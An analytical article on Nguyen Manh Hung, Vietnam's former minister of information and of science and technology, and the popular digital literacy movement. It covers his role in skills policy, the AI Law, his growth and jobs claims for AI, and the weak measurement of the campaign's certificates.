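# Nguyen Manh Hung on AI, Jobs and Digital Skills in Vietnam

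## Who is Nguyen Manh Hung, and what was his part in skills policy?

Nguyen Manh Hung, who no longer holds office, was Vietnam's Minister of Information and Communications from 2018 and its Minister of Science and Technology from February 2025 until April 2026. He is usually called Hung, because Vietnamese people go by their given names. Before entering government, he was an army general and the head of Viettel, the military's telecoms company. As a minister, he argued that digital technology, and later AI, would let Vietnam industrialise faster, and that ordinary people as well as engineers would have to learn to use it.

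Hung's ministries regulated the digital sector, ranked the provinces on their digital progress and promoted digital skills. Other ministers controlled schools, the national databases and the main budget decisions, and the Communist Party set the direction for all ministers. Hung is therefore only partly responsible for the success or failure of the programmes he announced.

### From the army to the ministry

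Hung became a soldier in July 1979 and studied at a signals school in the Soviet Union. He then spent almost two decades in the army's communications institutes and companies, first on the technical side and later in investment. These dates come from Bảo Bình's *Portrait of new Minister of Science and Technology Nguyen Manh Hung*, a profile for the newspaper Lao Động. In April 2005 he became a deputy general director of the corporation that is now Viettel. He became general director in February 2014 and was also chairman for his last two months there, June and July 2018.

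In August 2018 he moved to the Ministry of Information and Communications, first as acting minister. The job put him in charge of regulating his old company, Viettel, and its rivals. *Responsive Centralism* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2025), a journal article on the politics of Vietnam's digital programme, describes Viettel as one of three state firms that form the backbone of the country's digital infrastructure, with preferential treatment and state funding for some of the work. Hung had therefore carried out digital policy before he helped make it. He also sat on the Party's Central Committee from its 12th congress, and while information minister he was deputy head of the Party's propaganda department.

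The merger that gave him his last post was a by-product of something bigger. In January 2025 the Party approved a plan to shrink the central government, and one of its effects was to join Hung's ministry to the old Ministry of Science and Technology. The National Assembly approved the new structure on the morning of 18 February and Hung's appointment that afternoon. According to *Nguyen Manh Hung appointed Minister of Science and Technology* (2025), from Vietnam's Ministry of Science and Technology, the new body had 26 departments, 16 fewer than the two old ministries together, with 1,072 civil servants and 2,312 other public employees. It began work on 1 March, as VietNamNet reported. Oversight of the press and publishing did not come along: it went to the Ministry of Culture, Sports and Tourism. (The English version of Bảo Bình's profile has this transfer running in the wrong direction.)

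Hung left at the end of the government's term. According to Phạm's *Mr. Vu Hai Quan holds the position of Minister*, all 481 deputies taking part voted on 8 April 2026 to make Vu Hai Quan the new minister. Quan is a computer scientist who had led an AI laboratory at Vietnam National University Ho Chi Minh City, and he had been Hung's senior deputy since September 2025. The formal handover between the two men was on 9 April. Hoang (2026), in *Transfer of responsibilities for the Minister of Science and Technology*, lists Hung as a former member of the Central Committee, so he had also left that body by then. He left during a general change of government, in which 14 ministers and a new prime minister received appointment decisions. The new prime minister is also named Hung, and he is the "PM Hung" in the account from the Vietnamese Embassy in Madrid.

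At the handover, Quan said he hoped Hung would keep giving the ministry strategic advice. Hung has since spoken in public as a former minister. On 19 October 2026 he told a workshop at the Military Technical Academy in Hanoi that a research university should be judged by the large problems it solves. Dân trí covered the speech in *Đại học nghiên cứu mạnh không thể chỉ đếm đề tài* (2026), whose title means "a strong research university cannot just count projects". *Tướng Việt Nam cảnh báo về “thung lũng chết”* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik Việt Nam, gives a longer account, in which Hung distinguishes mastering a technology, or knowing how to do a job, from mastering a problem, or knowing which job is worth doing. He wanted the academy to replace scattered short projects with a few big questions, each pursued for five to ten years. He was discussing military research, not teaching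 the public to use AI, but his standard would be a demanding one for his own time in office.

### How Vietnam makes digital policy

Vietnam is a one-party state, and policy normally starts in the Party. Resolutions from the Party's Politburo (its small top leadership group) and Central Committee bind the whole state. The prime minister and the government turn them into decrees and programmes, the National Assembly passes any necessary laws, and ministries and provinces carry them out. Policy followed this pattern in Hung's first years as a minister. In 2019 the Politburo issued Resolution 52, its first full plan for what it called the Fourth Industrial Revolution. In 2020 the prime minister approved a National Digital Transformation Programme to implement the resolution, with numerical targets, and every ministry and province then had to write its own action plan.

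Most of what Hung said from 2025 onwards drew on Resolution 57, which the Politburo adopted on 22 December 2024. The resolution made science, technology, innovation and digital transformation one of the country's "strategic breakthroughs". To Lam, the Party's general secretary, heads the central steering committee that oversees it. Hung did a lot to explain this direction, though he did not set it. At his old ministry's review meeting for 2024, he called the coming merged ministry the central force in carrying out the resolution. He also compared Resolution 57 with Resolution 10, the farm reform of the 1980s that helped lift Vietnam out of poverty. "Resolution 10 liberated labor; Resolution 57 liberates creativity," he said. He took three rules from the comparison: manage by objectives without dictating methods, let professionals make decisions and hold them responsible for the results, and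 let people profit from what they invent.

Hung's parallel between the two resolutions was a forecast, because the first had decades of harvests behind it and the second was brand new. He said the second was meant to get Vietnam out of the middle-income trap, where a country has become too expensive for cheap manufacturing but cannot yet compete on technology.

The minister did this work under two committees, a government one led by the prime minister and To Lam's committee in the Party. The State Bank of Vietnam reported that Pham Minh Chinh, then prime minister, chaired the government committee's fourth meeting on 24 September 2025, with all 34 provinces and cities connected by video. Hung's successor is eleventh on the list of the Party committee's members that Vietnam's Ministry of Public Security published in August 2026, as a standing member below the deputy heads.

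### Which parts of skills policy were his

No single ministry was in charge of skills policy. Hung's first ministry was the chief regulator of telecoms and information technology, and it set technical standards jointly with the science ministry until the two merged under him. It also ran a university, the Posts and Telecommunications Institute of Technology, and an information technology college. After February 2025 he also controlled the National Technology Innovation Fund, and planned to spend at least 40% of it on helping organisations adopt AI. The popular digital literacy movement, launched that March, fell within his field, but it was a national campaign that involved many others.

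Nguyen and Nguyen note that the state has added digital literacy and coding to the national curriculum and digital skills to vocational courses. Hung could press for such changes but not order them. The Ministry of Education and Training was responsible for what schools and most universities taught.

The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, also controls key national databases and the government's cybersecurity centre, and in mid-2025 it opened the National Data Centre. Nguyen and Nguyen call it "arguably the most powerful actor in the digital realm". Two of the basic skills the state wants citizens to learn, using the national digital identity and staying safe online, depend on the ministry's systems and rules. Its minister also outranked Hung. When four institutions held a national conference on AI in September 2025, VietNamNet listed General Luong Tam Quang, the Minister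 of Public Security, among the Politburo members chairing it, and Hung among the members of the larger and less powerful Central Committee.

Other ministries were responsible for most of the funding. The Ministry of Finance handled tax incentives and supervised provincial budgets, and before 2025 a separate planning ministry financed digital infrastructure. According to the Vietnamese Embassy in Vienna, Ngo Van Tuan is finance minister and Hoang Minh Son is education minister in the government that took office in April 2026.

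Hung could not give orders to provincial leaders, but from 2020 his ministry ranked their provinces in a yearly Digital Transformation Index, which covered infrastructure, use of data, cybersecurity and human capital, among other things. Newspapers published the rankings, and the Party used the results when it reviewed officials for promotion, which gave Hung real leverage. The index probably worked better for goals that are easy to measure and quick to improve, such as the share of public services available online and the spread of 5G, than for skills that are much harder to measure, such as whether a farmer can tell a good chatbot answer from a bad one.

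Nguyen and Nguyen attribute the speed of Vietnam's digital programme to agreement among Party leaders, ministries, state companies and private technology firms, which all came to see it as being in their interest. This explanation gives any one minister only a small role. In the body of their article they discuss two general secretaries, two prime ministers and three technology executives who advise the prime minister, but they mention Hung only in the notes. They are not fully independent observers, since both work at a state research institute and Hung's ministry, the Ministry of Science and Technology, funded the work. They also judge the programme's results generously. But the ministry's funding would hardly give them a reason to play down its minister, so this part of their account deserves some trust. Hung most likely had considerable freedom over how to present, measure and promote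 digital policy, less over how to carry it out, and very little over its direction.

### The AI Law and the AI strategy

The clearest product of Hung's time at the science ministry is the AI Law. He announced it at the September 2025 conference, together with an update of the 2021 national AI strategy, and promised both by the end of the year. VGP's *Viet Nam to enact AI law in 2025* (2025), from the government's news portal, lists the principles the two texts were to share: manage AI according to its risks, make it transparent and accountable, put people at the centre, encourage domestic development, use AI to speed up growth, and protect Vietnam's control over its own technology and data. The strategy would rest on data, infrastructure and AI technology. That list leaves out people, but in the same speech Hung included "AI human resources" among the things AI development needs, along with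 institutions, infrastructure and culture.

The National Assembly passed the law in December 2025. VietNamNet grouped it with new laws on digital transformation and on science, technology and innovation, and with an amended law on high technology. It took effect on 1 March 2026, five weeks before Hung left, so most of the detail came under his successor. The law firm Morrison Foerster lists a decree, in force from 1 May, that covers everyone who develops, provides, deploys or uses AI systems in Vietnam. It also lists a government decision, in force from 15 August, that names 46 systems as high-risk and so subject to the strictest rules. Thirty-one of these are in transport and only three in education. Schools that already use one of the three have until September 2027 to comply. The Ministry of Science and Technology remains responsible for the law.

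### His speeches as evidence

Most of what the public knows of Hung's views comes from official texts. His own ministry published the account of his appointment. Its journal covered the handover, and a month earlier it had printed *Minister Nguyen Manh Hung* (2026), a text on double-digit economic growth with Hung named as the author. The government portal reported his plans for the AI Law. Until February 2025 his ministry also supervised all of Vietnam's newspapers and owned VietNamNet, so reporters had little reason to ask him awkward questions. Many of the English versions are translations, some of them poor, so a striking phrase may owe something to the translator.

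Hung's speeches are good evidence of what he wanted and of what he thought the Party wished to hear, but weak evidence that anything happened, because he talked about goals far more often than outcomes. At the September 2025 conference, nearly everything he described was still planned, including a national supercomputing centre, a shared platform for open data and AI skills for the whole population. The AI Law had a deadline, which the Assembly met, but the computing centre was only to come "promptly", which is too vague to check.

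Where the state did set numerical targets, the results were respectable but below target. The 2020 programme aimed to put Vietnam among the top 50 countries in the United Nations' ranking of online government by 2025. Vietnam climbed from 86th place in 2020 to 71st in 2024. The programme also called for the digital economy to reach 20% of GDP by 2025, and in 2024 it stood at 18.3%. Both figures measure services and output rather than what people had learned to do.

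## What did he expect AI to do to jobs, productivity and national competitiveness?

Hung expected AI to make nearly everyone in Vietnam more productive, help push growth to 10% a year and so make the country rich. He thought it would change jobs more than it would destroy them. He made this case most fully in a speech at the Hanoi conference of 15 September 2025, which his ministry's journal printed as *AI supports, but does not replace human thinking, values, and responsibilities* (2025), and in an article of 5 December, *Minister of Science and Technology Nguyen Manh Hung speaks about AI* (2025). The article mostly repeats the speech, but it adds a price for his main promise and leaves out a sentence about jobs.

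The Ho Chi Minh National Academy of Politics and the ministries of public security, defence and science hosted the September event, according to VietNamNet. That audience may explain why Hung focused far more on national defence and control of data than on workplaces.

### An AI assistant for everyone

Hung classed AI as infrastructure, like electricity, telecoms or the internet, and wanted to "AI-ize" Vietnam the way it had once electrified, only faster. On top of the planned supercomputing centre and open data, each citizen would get an AI assistant, and a mass literacy campaign would teach people to use it. In September he said that, as a result, "the population won't increase, but societal intelligence will at least double". He expected this to bring higher labour productivity, double-digit growth and greater national competitiveness.

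In a December article, Hung wrote that only officials of ministerial rank and above used to have assistants, who cost thousands of dollars, but that an ordinary citizen could now have an AI assistant for $10. He did not say whether that was a single payment or a monthly one. For 100 million people, a single payment would total $1 billion, while a monthly one, which is how companies usually sell chatbots, would total $12 billion a year. He also did not say who would pay. The vouchers he promised in the same article were for small and medium-sized firms that buy Vietnamese AI.

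The idea covered the whole population by September 2025, but it was at first limited to civil servants. In November 2024, while still information minister, Hung opened an international digital week in Quang Ninh province whose theme was virtual assistants. Nam Anh (2024) reported in *Minister highlights AI as core of Industry 4.0 during International Digital Week* that he wanted each civil servant to have one eventually, and that he stressed it should draw on data about the person and the organisation. Four days later Pham Minh Chinh, then prime minister, told a group of National Assembly deputies that virtual assistants were "even smarter than real assistants", a remark that Hoàng Văn Minh quotes in *Make AI an ally, not a threat*. In March 2025 Hung urged the leaders and staff of his newly merged ministry to use assistants more, according to BAVUTEX's *Lấy AI làm trọng tâm của KH&CN, đổi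 mới sáng tạo* (2025), whose title means "making AI the focus of science, technology and innovation".

The 2024 assistant would have had access to its user's files and procedures, but that access was lost in the expansion. A cheap general assistant used by a farmer or a shop worker can use only public information and what the user types in. Hung liked to say that technology is global but data is local, which suggests that the missing local data was the valuable part.

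Hung insisted on speaking of "AI transformation" rather than of applying AI. By this he meant a comprehensive, AI-based restructuring of how an organisation, an industry or the country operates, so that it gains new abilities in management, production and creative work. He compared the scale of this change to industrialisation. His argument therefore contains two routes to higher productivity. Individuals can do their present work with an AI assistant, or organisations can rebuild the work itself. The first is quick and cheap, and mass AI literacy serves it most directly. Many of the problems with Hung's case arise because he did not separate the two.

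### The growth arithmetic

Hung gave figures for growth but none for AI's share of it. In February 2025 he said that traditional sources could give Vietnam 7% growth a year and that technology had to add another 3 points. In another speech that year he asked for more than 5 of the 10 points to come from innovation (3), digital transformation (1 to 1.5) and science (1). The two versions conflict because the second leaves traditional sources less than 5 points, not 7. A minister may reasonably set quotas, and these look like quotas worked back from a 10% target rather than estimates of what technology can do.

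His long-run example was ten years of growth at 10% followed by ten at 7%. The first decade would multiply GDP by about 2.59 and the second by about 1.97, making the economy about 5.1 times as large. Most of that rise comes from the growth that Hung credited to traditional sources, since twenty years at 7% would already multiply GDP by about 3.9. Technology would have to deliver the three extra points in the first decade. Those points would be a substantial gain, leaving the economy roughly 32% larger after twenty years than steady 7% growth would.

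None of these figures isolates the effect of AI, let alone AI literacy. Trần Thọ Đạt, a former president of the National Economics University, and his team modelled the effect of AI as a whole. In their three scenarios, AI adds between 0.72 and 2.05 percentage points to yearly growth by 2030, according to Vietstock's *AI and Việt Nam's growth challenge* (2026). If Vietnam added those amounts to Hung's 7% for a decade, GDP would grow to between 2.10 and 2.38 times its starting size, compared with 2.59 times at 10%. Even in the best scenario, other technology would have to add about one point a year to reach 10%, which does not contradict Hung, because his 3 points covered all technology.

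Đạt's model gives weaker support for mass literacy. Over half of the effect could come from four sectors: information and communications technology, finance and banking, science and technology, and manufacturing. Đạt's team chose them because they already have digital skills and data, or because they can spread technology to the rest of the economy. A campaign for the whole population would direct much of its effort at people who work in other sectors.

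The much larger figure often mentioned alongside Hung's name came from Truong Gia Binh, chairman of the technology company FPT, who said at the September conference that AI "can increase labor productivity tenfold". Binh added that Hung often told people to have a "10X" mindset, but Hung promised at least a doubling of intelligence and gave no figure for productivity. A tenfold rise over twenty years would require productivity to grow by about 12% a year, well beyond even Hung's example. VietNamNet, which reported Binh's claim, gives no evidence for it, and FPT sells AI services. The same report puts AI's possible contribution at up to $80 billion, or 12% of GDP, by 2030, without attributing the projection.

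### Can an assistant double a country's intelligence?

"Social intelligence" has no unit, so nobody can check directly whether it has doubled. Hung seems to have counted each person and their assistant as two minds. Social intelligence would double on that count only if each assistant could contribute as much as a person and its owner had enough useful work for it to do.

For doubled intelligence to double output over twenty years, AI would have to add about 3.5 percentage points to growth every year. Đạt's best figure for 2030 is 2.05 points, which would make the economy about 50% larger if it lasted for twenty years. Hung never said that output would rise in proportion to intelligence, but if it doesn't, we can infer very little from the doubling about how rich Vietnam will become.

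Nguyễn Đình Trúc, the director of the Institute of Vietnam and World Economy, has explained that AI may make it easier for someone to answer questions, draft documents or prepare slides without making their firm more productive, particularly after the firm has paid for the AI. According to Vietstock's account of his view, AI creates value only when a firm builds it into its processes, with reliable data, people who can judge the output and clear rules about who is responsible for it. A firm that doesn't change how it works may only add to its costs, or make new mistakes if its staff trust AI too much.

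Electricity followed a similar course. Factories that replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first, and the large gains came when owners redesigned the factory floor around many small motors. Hung's favourite comparison, of AI to electricity, therefore supports his case for AI transformation and suggests that handing out AI assistants would not be enough.

Hung pictured AI as a person's helper, which leaves out AI agents that carry out whole tasks with little supervision. As agents improve, a doubling of the country's available intelligence becomes more plausible. But agents also weaken the link between literacy and output, because an agent that delivers a finished project can raise output without the average citizen learning anything. The gains then go first to whoever commissions the work.

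### What he said about jobs

Hung mainly argued that AI should serve people and not replace them in their jobs. He ended the September speech by calling AI an assistant that frees human labour for creative and higher-value tasks, "and that is where humans surpass AI". The December article lacks that sentence, but in it he called AI an assistant, a colleague and a tool, and repeated that humans make the final decisions.

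Both texts concede that AI raises "many issues regarding ethics, employment, and social trust". Hung concluded that Vietnam must therefore develop AI that is fast, safe and humane. He named no occupation at risk, gave no estimate of job losses and proposed no retraining or income support for people whose jobs disappear. The closest he came was to say that AI can solve its own problems, for example by training AI specialists. He warned that AI's problems in general might be greater than the atomic bomb, but he mentioned employment only as one item in that list of issues.

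Others in Vietnam were already more worried. A commentary by Hoàng Văn Minh cites Nguyen Thi Viet Nga, a National Assembly deputy, who feared mass unemployment among unskilled workers. It also describes automatic fabric cutters that each replace four or five manual workers. Because Vietnam exports clothes and shoes, this kind of automation is a more pressing issue there than the quality of officials' chatbots.

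### Who gains and who loses

By 2026 the discussion had shifted towards office work and young people. Hồ Đức Thắng, who sits on the National Assembly's culture and education committee, thinks people entering the labour market may face the most pressure, because they usually start by gathering information, preparing reports, writing simple code or doing administrative work. Experienced workers do better because they can tell a correct answer from a wrong one, and large firms with data and money have an advantage over small ones. If Thắng is right, the same $10 assistant is worth most to people who already know their job, so equal access would widen some gaps, at least at first.

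*AI creates opportunities for breakthrough while raising fears of labour displacement* (2026), from the state broadcaster VOV, collects similar views. Dao Viet Anh of Microsoft Vietnam says AI has already hit recruitment hard in media, data processing and system development, though he thinks it is so far changing how people work more than replacing them. Nguyen Minh Phong, an economist who used to work at a Hanoi research institute, expects the labour market to split further between those who adapt and those who do not, and workers to lose bargaining power. These are informed opinions, but neither man gives job numbers, and Anh's employer sells AI.

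Firm numbers for Vietnam are scarce. Nguyễn Thị Thúy (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Structural Transformation of Vietnam's Labor Market*, reports that 64.3% of workers are in informal jobs and more than 70% have no formal technical training. These workers have little protection if their jobs disappear and would find it hard to retrain. The paper also argues that AI is removing mid-skilled jobs, citing a fall in the share of workers with intermediate vocational qualifications from 5.2% in 2018 to 4.31% in 2024. This is weak evidence because it describes workers' qualifications, not the jobs they do. The paper's yearly figures also show that the share reached its low of 3.72% in 2022, before most people had heard of ChatGPT, and then rose. The paper also reports that AI could automate tasks worth 23.8% of private-sector working time, but that figure comes from a 2024 report by the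 Tony Blair Institute, a British think-tank, and not from Vietnamese workplaces.

The more useful part of the paper is a simple grid from the same report. It combines how fast a country adopts AI with whether AI mainly complements workers or replaces them. Fast adoption of AI that complements workers is the "Jet Stream", in which productivity jumps and new kinds of work absorb people who lose their old jobs. Fast adoption of AI that replaces workers is the "Whirlwind", in which jobs disappear faster than society can retrain people. With either kind of AI, slow adoption brings smaller gains and less disruption.

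Hung was asking for the Jet Stream, with adoption "as quickly as possible" and AI that supports people. A government can do a lot to speed up adoption with vouchers, targets and its own spending. Whether AI supports workers or replaces them depends on thousands of employers, who will each compare the cost of a machine with the cost of a wage. Hung said AI should not replace people, but he proposed nothing that would change that comparison.

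### Would it make Vietnam more competitive?

Even if Hung's earlier claims are right, AI may not make Vietnam more competitive, because competitiveness is relative. Thais, Indonesians and Indians can buy the same $10 assistant. If everyone's productivity rises by the same amount, Vietnam will be richer without gaining on other countries.

Hung gave several reasons why Vietnam might gain more than its rivals. It has a young population that likes technology, as well as its own data, language and problems, which foreign firms understand less well. It could also use its home market to grow its own AI companies. He argued that without applications there is no market, and that without a market Vietnamese AI firms stay small. Mass AI literacy could therefore also help these firms by creating potential customers. But those customers may well choose ChatGPT, which Hung named as a global application,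 in which case money leaves the country and dependence on foreign suppliers grows. His vouchers, which firms could spend only on Vietnamese AI, were a sensible response, but they did not influence what ordinary citizens chose.

He also said that every country that became an Asian "dragon" or "tiger" had taken advantage of a new industrial revolution, and that war had made Vietnam miss earlier ones. This argument leaves out countries that invested in a new technology and stayed poor, so we cannot use it to judge how likely such an investment is to succeed.

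The most serious objection is that AI could hurt Vietnam's current export industries. Nguyễn Thị Thúy argues that AI and automation are narrowing the gap in operating costs between developing and advanced economies in textiles, footwear and electronics assembly. If a factory needs few workers, low wages are a poor reason to build it in Vietnam. AI could then raise productivity in the remaining factories while making the country less attractive to new investors.

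Hung has a good reply to this. Vietnam cannot keep its low-wage advantage by holding back, because its competitors and customers will automate anyway. It can only choose whether to have workers who can use AI when that happens. Officials still in post make a similar point. In Viet Nam News' *Digital workforce drives productivity gains* (2026), Lê Minh Tâm says that spending on infrastructure, data and AI will struggle to deliver its full potential without a skilled workforce. Tâm runs a state training centre and so has an interest in saying this, but Trúc, who is much more sceptical about AI, also says that firms need people who can judge its output. The United Nations Development Programme's *Realizing AI's True Potential* (2025) likewise treats the effect of AI on well-being as a matter of choices.

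This narrower version of the argument is stronger than the one about doubled intelligence. In it, AI literacy helps other investments pay off but is not itself a source of growth. It also means people need to learn more. If experienced workers gain most because they can spot a wrong answer, teaching people to open an app and type a question will not help them much. They also need to check the reply, which in accounting or garment design takes knowledge of the trade that a short AI course cannot supply.

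## What is the popular digital literacy movement, and has it worked?

The popular digital literacy movement is a national campaign to teach everyone in Vietnam, from civil servants to elderly farmers, to use phones, online services and, more recently, AI. To Lam, the Party leader, called for it in November 2024, Pham Minh Chinh launched it as prime minister in March 2025, and Hung's ministry then defined the skills people should learn. The movement has reached many villages and offices, and local governments report high numbers of certificates. Nobody appears to have tested the learners independently, so it is unknown how much they can now do.

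### From 1945 to 2025

The movement takes its name from the 1945 literacy movement, which began within days of independence. More than nine in ten Vietnamese could not read at the time, and on 8 September 1945 the new government ordered free and compulsory literacy classes throughout the country. Nguyễn, Bùi and colleagues (2026) compare the two movements in *So sánh phong trào Bình dân học vụ*. They cite an estimate from the period that ordinary schooling for ten million illiterate adults would take 100,000 teachers and as much money as the whole 1940 budget of French Indochina. The government had neither, so it asked everyone who could read to teach those who could not. According to the Vietnamese histories the paper draws on, more than 2.5 million people, about a quarter of the illiterate adults, learned to read and write within a year.

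To Lam asked for a digital version on 18 November 2024. He assigned the Party's propaganda commission to prepare it with the education ministry, according to *DigMassEdu Movement*, a paper that responded to a request from the commission. His steering committee issued the founding plan on 21 March 2025. Five days later, when Hung had been science minister for five weeks, Chinh launched the movement and its online platform at Hanoi University of Science and Technology. Chinh said digital skills were as crucial as ending illiteracy had been 80 years earlier, according to VietnamPlus' *PM calls for nationwide digital literacy to empower citizens*.

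### What Hung's ministries contributed

The movement built on earlier work, much of it from Hung's years as information minister. Community digital technology teams, small groups of local people who help their neighbours with phones and online services, began work in 2022. By April 2025 more than 93,000 teams had over 450,000 members, or about five people each, according to Việt Nam News' *Digital literacy* (2025). In July 2024 the information ministry also sent out a first list of basic digital skills for citizens, *Khung kỹ năng số cơ bản dành cho người dân* (2024). It starts with recognising the parts of a device and the icons on its screen, and goes on to installing and updating apps.

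At the launch, Chinh told the science and education ministries to write a new framework for different groups of people. The science ministry issued one by ministerial decision on 29 April 2025. It had two main parts: a list of basic knowledge and skills, *Khung kiến thức, kỹ năng số cơ bản* (2025), and guidance on assessing and certifying them, *Hướng dẫn đánh giá và xác nhận hoàn thành* (2025). According to its text, the guidance is a task under the Party's founding plan, meant to give the whole country one objective basis for judging people's skills. Hung's ministry also worked with the propaganda commission on the national rollout plan and was developing an AI learning aide, according to VietnamPlus' *Digital Literacy for All* (2025).

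The university (HUST) built the platform with a police bureau of the Ministry of Public Security. HUST (2025) described it as "a true HUST product", while most press reports credit the ministry. The education ministry writes the lessons, and the propaganda commission coordinates everyone. So Hung's most important contribution was to define what a digitally literate person can do and how to check it. This matters because checking has turned out to be the weakest part of the movement.

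### How a villager gets a certificate

The local government's report on the movement's first year, UBND xã Cao Đức's *Báo cáo tổng kết 01 năm thực hiện Phong trào* (2026), describes how the movement works in Cao Duc, a commune of about 16,900 citizens in the northern province of Bac Ninh. Each of the 13 villages has a community digital technology team, and there is one more for the commune as a whole. The teams have 65 members in total, including village officials, youth union members, teachers and local police.

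A team member would meet her at the village hall or at home and help her install VNeID, the police ministry's digital identity app. By the end of May 2026, 12,564 people in the commune had the higher level of digital identity. She would then use VNeID to sign in to the national platform, which offers more than 3,000 free courses. Cao Duc's lessons cover using a smartphone, applying for government services online, paying without cash, spotting scams and opening an electronic health record. She would finish with a test on the platform, and her result would appear in VNeID.

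Cao Duc's officials wrote that they had told helpers to assist residents directly with creating an account, logging in, choosing a course and taking the tests. This is kind to nervous beginners and may well be a good way to teach them, but help during the test is a problem because a resident's certificate may then mostly reflect what the helper knows. The commune reported that 4,500 residents had studied on the platform and that 4,500 people had completed the programme. This 100% completion rate is a reason for doubt, because online courses normally lose many of their students. The same officials wrote that older people and casual workers still had trouble with smartphones and online services.

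Face-to-face classes may do more good than the platform, because people practise skills they can use and can go back to their teacher with questions. The classes leave less of a record, though. In September 2026 young volunteers were teaching evening classes in 12 village halls in Van Thang commune, according to VOV's *Những lớp "Bình dân học vụ số" sáng đèn ở Vạn Thắng* (2026). Quân đội Nhân dân's *Digital literacy campaign lays foundation for digital citizens in Phu Tho province* reports that Sung A Denh, a respected local man, has shown his neighbours how to install VNeID and promote their products online. Farmers in Dong Thap, in the Mekong Delta, have learned to keep production logs on their phones.

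State employees must take the same kind of lessons, but study is voluntary for everyone else, including private workers. Ninh Binh province ordered every official to complete the programme and get a certificate by 30 November 2026, according to VOV's *Ninh Bình yêu cầu công chức, viên chức hoàn thành* (2026).

### The targets

Vietnam has several overlapping targets for digital skills. The oldest, from the 2020 national programme, is for 70% of the population to have basic digital competence by 2030. The movement's founding plan of March 2025 set its own targets, and provinces then adopted theirs. In 2025, Can Tho aimed to train all its public employees and all its high-school and university students, and to certify nearly one million adults through VNeID, according to CAND's *“Digital literacy for all” movement brings digital knowledge, skills to public* (2025). Lao Cai, a mountainous northern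 province, aimed for 40% of its adults to meet the standard in 2026, according to Báo Văn Hóa's *Lào Cai phấn đấu 40% người dân trưởng thành đạt chuẩn* (2026). The government's newer strategy to 2030 calls for basic digital training for ten million people of working age, according to Biometric Update's *Vietnam approves national digital transformation strategy through 2030*, and an August 2026 target is for ten million workers to have basic AI skills.

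Officials mainly measure progress by the share of adults who have basic digital knowledge and the share who have a certificate in VNeID. They tend to report the first figure without explaining how they know it, whereas a computer can count certificates exactly. In Cao Duc commune, officials say 90% of adults have basic digital knowledge and skills, but the 4,500 people who completed the programme are only about 27% of citizens. That share would be higher if children were excluded, but certificates still could not account for the 90%.

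A month after the launch, the provincial newspaper Báo Trà Vinh (2025) listed three measures of digital learning: how many people the courses reach, what share of them finish, and what share of the population has basic skills. Only the third measures ability, and only the third needs a proper survey or test.

### What the results show

VietnamPlus reported that by mid-2025 almost 80% of adults were proficient in using smart devices, finding their way around digital services and protecting themselves from online threats. This is the most impressive national figure and the hardest to believe, because VietnamPlus gave no method and the movement was then about three months old. The 1945 campaign taught a simpler skill and still took a year to reach a quarter of illiterate adults. In April 2025, Việt Nam News cited two communes in Thai Binh province as examples of progress when a third of residents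 in one and half in the other could use online public services well.

The 80% cannot come from the common tests either, because those tests did not exist yet. The education ministry approved shared lessons and test questions for the public on 10 March 2026. At the end of May, the propaganda commission was still asking the ministry for assessment tools to go with them.

Even if the figure is right, we cannot tell from it what the movement achieved. Many Vietnamese adults could already use a smartphone, and more than 61 million electronic identity accounts were active a week before the launch. Without a measurement from before March 2025, we cannot separate people who learned something from people who received a certificate for what they already knew.

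Local results are even harder to compare. After one year, Dong Thap reported that 87% of adults had basic digital skills and that 87% of people had certificates on VNeID, according to Lao Động's *Digital literacy contributes to the formation of the population in Dong Thap*. The two numbers are probably identical because the province treats the certificate as proof of the skill. Ho Chi Minh City, with about 14 million people and far more technology companies, counted just over 77,700 participations in 2025 and 2026. VOV's *77.700 người dân tại TP.HCM tham gia bình dân học vụ số* (2026) reports these as individual people, but someone who came to three classes may have been counted three times. Only 7,900 of the city's officials had completed the programme on the platform, according to Dân trí's *7.900 công chức, viên chức TPHCM đã hoàn thành* (2026). In neighbouring Dong Nai, nearly 12,500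 learners had finished every online module by October 2026, according to Báo Đồng Nai's *Gần 12,5 ngàn học viên hoàn thành toàn bộ chuyên đề* (2026).

The gap probably exists because provinces count different things and some push certificates much harder. Farmers in the Mekong Delta are very unlikely to be so far ahead of office workers in Ho Chi Minh City. The smaller numbers are perhaps more believable because they count people who completed a particular course, though they don't measure ability.

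The Party seems to have had similar doubts. Its propaganda commission's plan for the second year, *Kế hoạch triển khai một số nhiệm vụ, giải pháp trọng tâm* (Ban Tuyên giáo và Dân vận Trung ương, 2026), warns repeatedly against treating the work as a formality and chasing impressive results. It tells inspectors to check whether people can use digital services and how often they do, as well as counting classes. The commission set itself a deadline of 30 June 2026, more than a year after the launch, to write a common set of indicators.

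Actual use would be a much better measure than certificates. If the farmer in Cao Duc renews her health insurance by phone, without help, six months after her course, the course probably worked. But the commission made provincial Party leaders answerable for results and put those results into their year-end reviews, so they will want high numbers. The platform records every test automatically, but its records don't show who took the test.

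### From digital skills to AI

Hung extended the idea to AI. In mid-2025 he called "digital language" a third language for the Vietnamese, after Vietnamese and English. He compared mass AI literacy to learning English in his September speech and to the 1945 literacy movement in his December article. Mass AI literacy was the training side of his plan to give everyone an AI assistant.

The comparisons lead to quite different expectations. Learning to read is a threshold, and a campaign can get an adult past it in months. English takes years, people reach very different levels, and many who study it at school never use it. AI literacy, which includes checking what a tool produces and knowing its risks, looks more like English. It differs from both in that a Vietnamese speaker can talk to an AI program in Vietnamese from the first day, though being fluent does not help much with judging the answer.

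Officials got AI training first. By December 2025 every ministry and province had run courses on AI and digital applications for its staff, according to CAND, and a national conference on using AI that September had linked nearly 4,000 locations. Ordinary people had a few local options, such as an AI section that Da Nang's public service call centre opened on the messaging app Zalo. The national platform still had no general course on AI when Hung left office, and in May 2026 the commission asked the education ministry to add one by 30 June.

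Officials have stayed ahead of ordinary learners since then. On 4 December 2026, VOV's *Cán bộ, công chức Đà Nẵng học kỹ năng số* (2026) reported that Da Nang could use 136 free short phone lessons on digital skills and AI from the National Assembly's Standing Committee, also meant for civil servants. So for most of Hung's time as science minister, ordinary learners in the movement were learning to use a phone and a digital identity, and mass AI literacy was mainly something he talked about.

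### Is AI literacy like learning to read?

Nguyễn and colleagues think the state has the same purpose in both movements, which is to give everyone the minimum skill that society demands at the time. They also see a basic difference. The alphabet is finite and fixed, but technology keeps changing, so a single campaign cannot teach people everything they will need, and they must learn to keep teaching themselves. The four authors worked from policy documents and histories, and did not try to measure whether either movement was effective. Their argument is strong and does not depend on such a measurement.

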